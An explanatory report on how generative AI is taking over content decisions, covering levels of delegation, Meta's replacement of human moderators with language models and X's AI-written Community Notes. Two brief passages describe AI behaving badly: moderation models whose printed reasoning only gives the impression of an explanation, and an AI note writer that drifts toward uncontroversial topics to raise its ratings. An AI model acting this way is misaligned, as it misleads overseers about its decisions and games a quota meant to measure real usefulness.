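# Will generative AI make more of the decisions about content, and how fast?

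## What it means for AI to decide about content, and why people disagree about the pace

A decision about content is a choice to publish, remove, rank, label, summarise, fund or accept a piece of text, image, audio or video. Newspaper editors, search companies, grant committees, librarians, scientific journal referees and social network moderators all make such decisions. Software has played a part in some of these decisions for decades. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media on request) has also played a part since about 2023, mostly through large language models, or LLMs. These are trained on vast amounts of text and can assess whether a post breaks a written rule. An AI system "decides" when its output settles a matter that a person used to settle. This handover is called delegation, whether or not a person can later overrule the result.

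Most decisions about content matter little, such as when a filter sends an advertisement for pills to the spam folder. A decision is consequential when it changes what many people see, or when someone loses an account, income, a grant or a publication because of it. It also matters how easily the decision can be undone, which can be harder than it looks. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes how automated systems removed thousands of YouTube videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war. YouTube can restore a video in moments, but only if somebody asks, and an investigator who never learned that the video existed will not ask for it.

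### Five degrees of delegation

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use five levels, named after the role of the person who gives the AI system its task: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Decisions about content also affect the author of the post, who did not give the system its task and has no place in that scheme. A scale for content therefore has to show where the author can object.

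Suppose a resident of an occupied town uploads a photograph of an armed group's flag over the local school, with a caption that mockingly repeats the group's slogan. The platform bans support for the group but allows news reporting and condemnation.

At the lowest degree of AI decision-making, the AI only makes suggestions. For example, a moderator sees the note "possible support for a banned group" beside a post, but she still reads the caption, checks the policy and decides for herself.

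At the next level up, the AI drafts a decision and a person approves it. The moderator now sees a finished decision to remove the photograph, with a reason and a message to the resident. Nothing happens until she approves it, but approving takes one click, which is easier than arguing for a different decision.

Next, the AI decides and a person checks a sample of its decisions. The AI removes the photograph seconds after it is uploaded. If the platform's quality team rechecks one removal in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that the team will never look at this one.

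In another arrangement, the AI decides and a person hears appeals. The photograph disappears as before, but now the resident has to start any review, which means noticing the removal, finding the form and making a case.

At the highest degree, the AI's decision is final. The photograph stays down, either because the platform doesn't allow appeals or because a second automated system rejects the appeal.

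A platform can use several of these arrangements at once. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes automated systems that leave some posts up, take others down and send the rest to a person. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can limit a strong model to suggestions and let a crude one act alone. The degree of autonomy can also change over time. Gorwa and colleagues recount that Facebook said in 2016 it would not automatically remove content that matched a shared database of terrorist material. By 2019 it was automatically blocking hundreds of thousands of matches.

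The formal degree can also overstate how much people use their power. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even against contrary evidence. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the tendency to how people ration their attention. The same paper gives a reason to expect the bias with LLMs: their fluent explanations make their advice look more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. A moderator who approves several hundred drafts a shift may therefore rarely use her power to reject one.

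### Automated moderation before language models

The oldest tools work from lists. A spam filter or word filter looks for forbidden terms, so it would catch the slogan in the resident's caption but miss the mockery. Hash matching checks files against a list of hashes, which are short strings of data computed from images, videos or sound recordings to identify them. Platforms mostly use perceptual hashes, which are based on features that people notice, such as the corners in a picture, so that a cropped or watermarked copy still matches. A match shows only that a file is a copy, or nearly a copy, of one on the list. If the armed group had published the same photograph as propaganda, the resident's version would match too, whatever she wrote underneath.

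A classifier can handle material that nobody has seen before. People label many examples as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and a training procedure finds statistical patterns that distinguish the two. The classifier then gives each new post a score. According to Gorwa and colleagues, Facebook used such scores to order the queue for its specialist terrorism reviewers, and removed posts without review only when the score was very high. Because the classifier is trained only on the examples and never processes the policy itself, a change of policy can mean labelling new examples.

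These methods date back to at least 1993, when a filter called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation was released by accident on Usenet, an early network of discussion boards. In 2006, under pressure from media companies, YouTube began experimenting with copyright matching. The resulting system, Content ID, lets rights holders block a matching video or take a share of its advertising revenue. Other platforms adopted PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching tool, to detect images of child abuse. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Users tried to upload copies at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours, and Facebook's systems blocked about 1.2 million of those uploads before they appeared. In the second quarter of that year, automated systems were the first to flag over 87% of the 9 million videos that YouTube removed.

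In March 2020 the pandemic sent content moderators home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove less and stay accurate or let software remove more, knowing that some of the videos would have broken no rule. It chose to remove more, and took down 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reported that Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech, up from 9.6 million the quarter before, but on less suicide and self-injury content, where it relied heavily on people. Both companies brought reviewers back during the year.

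### What a language model changes

Automation therefore predates LLMs, which add the ability to apply a written policy to cases that call for judgement. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which the platform combines an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt, *q*. The model returns a label, its reasoning and p(y = 1 | q), its estimate of the probability that the content violates the policy, given the prompt. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's description, stated country and recent posts. This context could show whether the person who posted the photograph of the flag supports the group or is a resident who loathes it.

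The platform changes the policy by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model built for this purpose, gives the example of a gaming forum that writes its own rule to identify posts about cheating. In practice, a model can be given examples as well as written rules. One experiment in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave the model ten past decisions for each kind of violation and ten harmless posts for contrast, and reduced the policy to its list of labels because posts with many images could have made the prompt too long.

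*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) explains the change using legal theory's distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because whoever applies it must weigh the circumstances. Word lists work like rules, but LLMs work more like officials applying a standard, even when the platform has written its policy as rules. They may recognise that members of a minority are reclaiming a slur, or that "global bankers" is a coded reference to Jews, though the policy lists neither case. This flexibility also lets a model apply criteria it learned in training that differ from the published policy. The reasoning the model prints is a poor safeguard because, according to Keydar and colleagues, it gives only the impression of an explanation.

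### The case for growth and the case for delay

OpenAI, which sells access to its models, argued early for using AI to make more content decisions. In *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the company promised more consistent labels and less work for human moderators. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, told Semafor, in *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, that the method "reduces the content policy development process from months to hours" and removes the need to recruit a large group of moderators. OpenAI conceded at the time that GPT-4 did worse than experienced moderators, though better than people with light training. Developers have long since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models, and that improvement is part of the argument for wider use.

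Volume also pushes companies toward AI, since no workforce could have inspected the Christchurch uploads one by one as they arrived. Another reason is language coverage. When Meta announced in 2026 that it would rely on more advanced AI for moderation, it claimed that the models could work in 98% of the languages people speak online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, saw potential for AI to improve moderation in languages it has served badly and to spare reviewers the most horrific material. Competition could add to the pressure, because a company that pays for human review has higher costs than a rival that does not.

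York and McSherry (2026) take the opposing view in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. They argue that wrongful removals and missed harassment are "a predictable consequence of deploying automated systems to make complex judgments" about language and culture at scale. A model that misreads a slogan can repeat the error across every post that contains it, unlike a tired moderator who misreads one caption. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) blames the training data, "a warped mirror of past language", which lags behind the way a community talks now. *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at Spotify, lists accountability among five open problems, along with the sensitivity of verdicts to the structure and formatting of the prompt. These two problems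 are related, because it is hard to say who made a decision that a change of layout can reverse.

Institutions and habits may also delay the shift. Law can require a human reviewer or a right of appeal. But it can also speed up automation, and Gorwa and colleagues point out that short legal deadlines for removing content in effect force platforms to automate. Public distrust may make a newspaper or a ministry hesitate where a social network would not. If checking an AI system's work takes almost as long as doing the work, an employer gains little by delegating it. And if people use chatbots mostly for entertainment, their heavy use is weak evidence about who will make consequential decisions. Some forecasters also argue that institutions generally absorb new technology slowly.

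Much of the case against delegating content decisions to AI concerns what platforms should do, so someone can accept all of it and still expect a fast handover. York and McSherry take this position, treating the use of AI in moderation as settled and arguing about its conditions. Objections slow the handover only where they reach the people who choose the software, through a court, a lost customer or a bill.

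### Three measures of pace

People also disagree about the pace because they count different things. The most common figure, the share of decisions that AI makes, is easy to misread. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in March 2021 that more than 95% of Facebook's hate-speech removals were "done by an AI". But the company's own figure from four months earlier, 94.7%, measured how often software had found the post first. A person can still decide what happens to a post that software finds. In normal times, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos each quarter that its software had flagged. A share of removals also leaves out every decision to keep a post up.

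The second measure is the stakes of the decisions. A system that handles 99% of spam may affect people's lives less than one that handles a tenth of account closures. YouTube's conduct in 2020 shows that software can make many more decisions without a matching rise in stakes. Its software removed far more videos, but the company did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a creator's account, for most removals that no person had reviewed.

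The remaining measure is how often people can and do overrule the system. Creators filed 325,000 appeals against YouTube's removals in the second quarter of 2020 and won back 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube thus reversed about half of the decisions that were appealed, up from a quarter in the previous three months, but the restored videos were only 1.4% of all removals. Neither figure is the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, yet many of them never do. At Facebook, appeals fell that quarter because the company could not always offer them, Rosen explained. A low number of reversals may therefore mean that the software is accurate, that people had no way to appeal, or that reviewers defer to the software's decision.

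## Meta: language models in place of human moderators

Facebook's automation in 2020 was an emergency measure. Its parent company Meta, which also owns Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, is now making a change it intends to keep, and has moved faster than its public timetable suggested.

### The 2025 plan for product risk reviews

The earliest of these plans concerned Meta's products rather than its users' posts. Before the company changes a feature, reviewers check whether the change could expose private data, put teenagers at risk or help false stories spread. On 31 May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that Meta meant to give much of this work to AI. According to the version carried by the radio station WYSU (2025), one motive was competition with TikTok, OpenAI and Snap, as Meta hoped AI would help it move faster. Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments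 and launch AI ad tools*, a short digest of the coverage, puts the goal at up to 90% of risk assessments. People would still assess novel and complex cases, and Meta's European operations would keep more manual oversight.

Until then, humans had to approve updates, according to Fortune (2025). Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta from 2020 to 2022, accepted that the company could streamline the process but warned that the quality of the reviews would suffer if it went too far.

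A risk review can determine whether a new recommendation feature or sharing button goes live, which can change what millions of people see, but it does not determine what happens to individual posts. The plan also resembled what Meta attempted in moderation a year later. In both, Meta aimed for about nine in ten and promised that people would handle the hardest cases.

### Language models enter moderation

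Two days before NPR's report, Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that, in content moderation, LLMs were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". It did not name the areas or the test it used.

According to the same document, Meta had begun to let LLMs take posts out of moderators' review queue when the model was highly confident that they broke no rule. The queue contains posts that users have reported or software has flagged. For example, if someone reports an insult that the model judges to be banter between friends, the post stays up and no moderator reads it. Meta said this let its reviewers concentrate on posts that were more likely to break the rules.

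At the time, Meta had lost confidence in some of its older automation. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes, excluding actions against mass spam. In January 2025 it decided to enforce less. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence threshold for removals by the others, and soon began testing Community Notes, which users write and rate. By August, Meta claimed in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Meta could therefore use LLMs both to do the work of reviewers and to improve on classifiers that had performed badly.

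Under Meta's lighter enforcement, Instagram left up most of the accounts and posts that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported because its researchers considered them hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of 150 accounts and eight of 103 posts, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The exercise tested Meta's change of policy and not its LLMs, and the League may define hateful or extremist content differently from Meta. But in 20 cases Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The alternative to AI review in those cases was no review, and a comparison between AI and human moderators leaves them out.

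Meta still described the stronger models as an experiment at the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), dated 11 December, describes one test in which the latest LLMs beat both the existing software and human review at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. The company expected to make the transition "over the next few years".

### From announcement to half the work

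On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy the more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these are firms such as Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reports that there are thousands of contract workers and that Meta did not say how many it would drop.

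The announcement also introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram. Users can ask it why a post was removed and what they can do about it, and it typically replies in under five seconds. If an AI system removes a user's post, the user may now turn first to another AI system for help.

By June, LLMs had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The article also reported that Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. A review request is an item that would otherwise go to a person, so the half is a share of the human workload, not of all moderation decisions, many of which older software already made alone. It also does not mean that half of the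 moderators had left.

Summaries of the article disagree about when Meta reached that point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025. heise online gives no year, while Social Media Today (2026) writes that AI tools "now" manage 50% of the tasks. Meta's own documents point to 2026. The company was still testing its advanced models in December 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published on the day of the March announcement, describes Meta as beginning to deploy them. These models could therefore hardly have been doing half of its reviewers' work in 2025. LLMs did clear some posts from the queue that year, which may explain the earlier date, but Meta said it did this "in certain circumstances".

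Meta went from testing language models to giving them about half of its human moderators' workload in roughly six months, if the figure of one half dates from 2026. The rest may take longer, because a company will probably hand over its easiest cases first and the target of nine in ten covers only some types of content.

It is not yet clear whether Meta will meet that target. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers January to June, credits LLMs with reducing nudity on Facebook, but its overview does not give their share of reviews. Press accounts of what Meta employees told the *Guardian* in late November, five weeks before the deadline, do not give it either.

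Meta's motive is also in dispute. The *Financial Times*' sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars, helping to pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to quality. Either way, contractors lose their work first, as Meta lets their firms' contracts lapse. Meta's own staff also faced cuts, under a wider plan to shrink many teams by 60%. Reuters uncovered the plan, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* discusses it.

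### How the system works

Meta's partial public descriptions of the system, together with press reports, suggest what would now happen to the resident's photograph of the armed group's flag. Matching tools and classifiers would still examine it first, since Meta describes integrating the new models into existing processes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), and describes LLMs closing gaps left by other methods in its enforcement report. If the older tools did not settle the case, the photograph would need a review, which is increasingly done by an LLM instead of a moderator.

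According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. These decisions give the models thousands of examples of how Meta applies its rules in disputed cases, which the written policy cannot supply. A model can also pick up the reviewers' habits, so if moderators regularly misread a dialect, the model will tend to misread it too. Meta may later run short of new examples, because fewer human reviews mean fewer human decisions about new slang or a new conflict.

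Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Two models can apply the same rule differently, so such a switch can matter to users as much as a policy change, even if the written rules stay the same. Meta stressed in March that its Community Standards would not change.

Meta compares a model's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers before the model makes real decisions. It promises to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten the existing systems in all its tests, and to keep monitoring each model afterwards. That promise is hard to reconcile with a year-end target, because if the tests decide when each area moves over, Meta can only forecast the date. One insider told the *Financial Times* that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, and others complained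 that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

People still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and handle reports to law enforcement. They also make the final decision when someone appeals against the loss of an account. Users can appeal against the removal of a post too, but Meta does not say that a person makes the final decision in those cases. If Meta removed the resident's photograph, she could appeal, but she would have no assurance that a person would read her appeal unless she lived in the European Union, where the law requires some human involvement.

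### What Meta's test results show

Meta's broadest claim is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, on average, and find 10% more actual violations. A platform can always find more violations by accepting more mistakes, as YouTube did in 2020 when it chose to remove more. A system that improves on both is better at telling violations from harmless posts.

The size of the improvement depends on what "13% fewer mistakes" means. If ten of every 100 removals are wrong, which is close to the rate Meta reports for its platforms, and a new system finds 10% more violations, correct removals rise from 90 to 99. If the 13% refers to the number of wrongful removals, they fall from ten to 8.7. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, but the system removes more posts overall, so wrongful removals fall only to about 9.4, or by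 about 6%.

In Meta's early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught. User reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities, and views of ads with scams or other serious violations fell by 7%.

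These areas suit software unusually well because scams are numerous and follow patterns, and a system can check facts such as a false web address or a login from a new place. Satire and political slogans provide no comparable facts to check. If the 60% and 13% figures come from comparable tests, and the 13% average includes the area that improved by 60%, then the other areas improved by less than 13% on average, and some may have got worse.

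Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Aswad and colleagues, responding for the Oversight Board, paraphrased this as 98% of the languages that people speak online. That would be a much stronger claim, because a limited number of large languages accounts for most internet users. Neither figure measures how well the models perform in any of the languages. A model could review posts in Amharic but make more mistakes than an Ethiopian reviewer would.

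Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the public accounts of the overall figures do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and nobody outside Meta has verified the results. The definition of an error is particularly important because someone has to decide the right answer for each post. If Meta's most experienced reviewers do so, then "humans" in the comparison probably means ordinary reviewers, many of them contractors working at speed. Beating them is useful, but it does not show that an LLM matches a specialist who knows the region and has time to think.

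It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The *Financial Times* had already reported the 13% and the 10% in June, along with the switch from Gemini to Muse Spark. In November a spokesperson gave the same two numbers as the result of "the latest tests". Muse Spark may perform exactly as well as the earlier system, or the numbers may describe a model that Meta has since replaced. In March, Aswad and colleagues had asked Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones and to run regular audits of actual performance. Results of that kind would show which explanation is right.

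Meta regularly publishes one measure of its mistakes, enforcement precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta reported that it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and that by the end of June 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The measure covers removals by every method, so it cannot isolate the effect of LLMs, and Meta calculates it without outside checks. Still, it is evidence against a general collapse in accuracy while LLMs took over much of the reviewers' work.

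A precision of 90% leaves many mistakes. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over half a million a day. Software can also fail suddenly. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a brief period in the last quarter of 2025.

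Meta's measure of what its systems miss is harder to interpret. The company estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, by labelling a sample. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to LLMs. But Meta had said in March that it would also begin using AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The labelling method affects the estimate. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise when Meta changed the training of its human reviewers in late 2025. If similar models now both remove nudity and measure what remains, the estimate may leave out images that the removal models missed.

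### What insiders and monitoring groups report

On 25 November 2026, the *Guardian* published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees. One called the change "really a mess". Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all’intelligenza artificiale*. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

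The employees made three complaints about the AI systems. The systems misunderstand context, especially outside English, and so remove posts that break no rules. They work much faster than people, so each fault affects more users. And users who lose a post or an account now find it much harder to reach anyone who can restore it, even if they know someone at the company.

These witnesses know firsthand how small their teams have become and how hard it is to get a case reviewed. They are less able to judge the overall error rate, because they see only the cases that have gone wrong. People who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may also judge the replacement harshly. Meta answered with its test results, pointed out that users can appeal, and called claims that it enforces its rules according to political affiliation or advocacy "baseless".

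Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it recorded 657 incidents from 44 countries across all platforms, 514 of them on Meta's, according to Infobae, which relies on a description of the group's report by the site Tech Times. The monthly average on Meta's platforms therefore rose from about 18 to about 86, nearly a fivefold increase. The most often cited comparison overstates the rise because it attributes all 657 incidents to Meta's platforms.

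7amleh, which tracks restrictions on Palestinian content, recorded 307 cases in May 2026 and 114 in June. Its *Quarterly Report April–June 2026* (2026) cautions that a decrease of this kind may reflect changes in how users report. The counts include only the cases 7amleh managed to document, so they can also rise because the group has become better known or activists have learned to report to it, as well as because Meta removes more. A recorded takedown is not necessarily a mistake or the work of an LLM.

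Other causes certainly contributed in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of the year, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. The government had cut platforms' deadline for obeying takedown notices from 36 hours to two. Much of the blocking was of identical copies, which can be found without a language model.

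Some of Repro Uncensored's cases look like errors. In late 2025, before the March announcement, more than 50 organisations that support LGBTQ people or help women obtain abortions reported that Meta had removed or restricted their accounts. Wells, in *LGBTQ+ and abortion organisations claim Meta is silencing their accounts*, reports that Meta said it had since restored over half of the accounts Repro Uncensored had highlighted. Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University, saw a familiar pattern in which Meta reverses a decision after public criticism. If she is right, the number of restored accounts reflects publicity as well as Meta's error rate, and people without a campaign group behind them may have fared worse.

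The group's data on appeals support the employees' third complaint more directly. The group knew of an appeal in 296 of the cases from 2026 and could document a response in only 98 of them. It is unclear whether a person wrote any of those responses. In June the Oversight Board had recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

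Delay can do as much harm as a wrong decision. If Meta restores an account a week after a vote, the campaign has gone without it when it was most needed. The recorded cases Key4biz lists include the suspension of the American protest account "No Kings" on the eve of the midterm elections, and restrictions on profiles linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign.

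### How fewer errors can produce more mistakes

Meta's figures and the employees' complaints can both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. Meta reports how often a system is wrong, while users and staff experience the total number of mistakes. An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose human moderators review 10 million posts in a month and get 5% of them wrong, which is 500,000 mistakes. An LLM that makes 13% fewer mistakes on the same posts makes 435,000, an error rate of 4.35%. But LLM reviews are fast and cheap, so the company may begin to review posts it used to ignore. If the volume triples to 30 million at the same error rate, the LLM makes 1,305,000 mistakes. Meta's report of a more accurate system and its employees' reports of more than twice as many mistakes could then both be true.

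| | Reviews | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moderators | 10,000,000 | 5% | 500,000 |
| LLM, same volume | 10,000,000 | 4.35% | 435,000 |
| LLM, triple volume | 30,000,000 | 4.35% | 1,305,000 |

Even a 15% increase in volume would cancel the improvement, since 11.5 million reviews at a 4.35% error rate again produce about 500,000 mistakes. More mistakes would not necessarily make the larger system worse, because the additional reviews would also find scams and threats that nobody had looked at before, and some of the mistakes would leave up posts that would have stayed up anyway. Whether the extra reviewing is worthwhile depends on how many of the mistakes remove a post or an account, and on how easily its owner can get it back.

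An average can also hide which users the errors affect. Suppose that 8 million of the same 10 million posts are in English and other large languages, and 2 million are in smaller ones. At a 5% error rate, human moderators make 400,000 mistakes in the first group and 100,000 in the second. If the LLM makes 25% fewer mistakes in the large languages (300,000) and 35% more in the smaller ones (135,000), the total is 435,000, the same 13% improvement as in the first example. Yet employees who handle complaints in the smaller languages would see the system get worse.

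Appeals can become harder to handle for the same reason. In the example where volume triples, there are 2.6 times as many mistakes. If the same proportion of wronged users appeal and the company has halved its appeals team, each remaining reviewer has more than five times as many justified appeals to review. The company can avoid that backlog by hiring more people, which uses up some of the savings, or by letting an AI system decide the appeals too.

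## X: AI writes the fact-checks, people vote on them

At Meta, a language model increasingly decides what happens to a post, and a person may look at the case afterwards. On X, formerly Twitter, AI systems write most of the fact-checks that appear under posts, but X publishes one only if enough users vote for it. MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X* reported that X insisted humans were "still in charge" when it opened the fact-checking programme to AI.

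The decision to publish a fact-check matters because it affects how far a post spreads. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, cites research in which reposts fell by 46% once a fact-check appeared.

### How a note reaches the public

X calls the programme Community Notes. It began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta has since copied it. Suppose someone shares the photograph of the flag over the school and claims it shows a different country. A contributor, who can be any user accepted into the programme, writes a short note explaining where the photograph comes from and links to a source. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as "good sources" or "note not needed". Only contributors can see the note at this stage.

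A simple majority would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. X therefore uses a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating, i(rater) is how generous the rater tends to be, and f(rater) and f(note) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from past ratings. It is not given anyone's political leaning, although in practice the viewpoint number closely follows the division between left and right. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness score.

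If forty raters with similar views like a note and raters with opposing views dislike it, the product of the two viewpoints can account for those ratings, so the helpfulness score stays low. If twelve raters who usually disagree all like a note, their viewpoints cannot account for the agreement, so the score rises. Once the score passes a threshold, X labels the note helpful and shows it to everyone under the post.

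In practice the algorithm needs about ten ratings to class a note as helpful and about five to class it as not helpful. Most notes never get a verdict. DiResta (2026), in Indicator's newsletter *Briefing*, found 88% of notes still waiting for more ratings. Many of these have too few raters, while others have plenty of support but only from one side.

### The interface for AI writers

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can connect a program to X's interface, which supplies posts and accepts notes on them. Contributors see a label on each AI-written note.

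A new AI writer must pass an automated test on its 50 most recent notes before contributors see any of them. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A second model scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 15 of the 50 must score above the 20th percentile of past helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th percentile. When Miller and colleagues wrote, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had gone on to publish notes, and 19 of those were still active.

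AI writers must choose posts from feeds that X provides. These feeds contain posts that users have questioned, either by formally requesting a note or in other ways, such as asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The smallest feed contains the posts with the strongest demand for a note. Larger feeds receive posts sooner, but a smaller proportion of their posts need a note.

| Feed | Posts a day, June 2026 | Median age of posts | What an AI writer needs for access |
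|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10 hours | No record required |
| Large | 2,308 | 10 hours | 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% rated not helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | 9 hours | The same |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3 hours | The same, plus at least 100 more helpful than not-helpful notes in 90 days |

The hit rate also determines how many notes a writer may submit each day:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not-helpful notes) / all counted notes

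Suppose a writer has 200 counted notes, of which 30 are helpful, 10 are not helpful and 160 have no verdict. Its hit rate is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. With 50 helpful notes instead of 30, its hit rate would double to 20% and its limit would rise tenfold to 500 notes a day, the maximum.

X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the better result. The 14-day version leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, which reduces the penalty for writing notes on posts that few people see. The limit cannot exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, which prevents sudden jumps. If at least eight of a writer's last ten verdicts are "not helpful", X cuts the limit to two notes a day.

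This quota protects volunteers from a flood of bad notes, but it also rewards writers for avoiding controversial subjects. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), by Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, describes this effect. Her AI writer specialises in false claims about US elections, on which raters seldom agree. To increase its output and improve its ratings, it began writing about health. Raters liked its notes on harmless questions such as the causes of body odour, but reacted badly when it explained that studies show COVID vaccines are safe.

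### Growth in the AI share

The growth of AI in Community Notes can be measured by its share of all notes written or by its share of notes rated helpful, which are the ones the public sees. AI's share of helpful notes has usually been higher, because its notes have been rated helpful more often than those written by people.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street, counted 31,464 AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026. They made up 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of helpful ones. These are averages over a period in which both shares grew rapidly from close to zero. In early November, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) attributed between 5% and 10% of each day's visible notes to eight AI accounts. The publication Indicator put the AI share of helpful notes at 11% in December and about 18% in early January. Its public tracker showed 22.9% in February,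 according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*.

Indicator found that by May, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes. Most of the output came from X, though Indicator believed that hobbyists and researchers were behind the leading bots. Miller and colleagues revealed in September that the company ran the largest AI writer under several accounts. DiResta's analysis of that month's notes gives the latest figure.

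| Period | AI share of all notes | AI share of helpful notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.2% | | R Street |
| Early November 2025 | | 5–10% (eight accounts) | CJR |
| December 2025 | | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | | about 18% | Indicator |
| Early February 2026 | | 22.9% | Silverman and Mantzarlis |
| 1–23 March 2026 | 12.7% | | R Street |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | | 50.3% (eight accounts) | Indicator |
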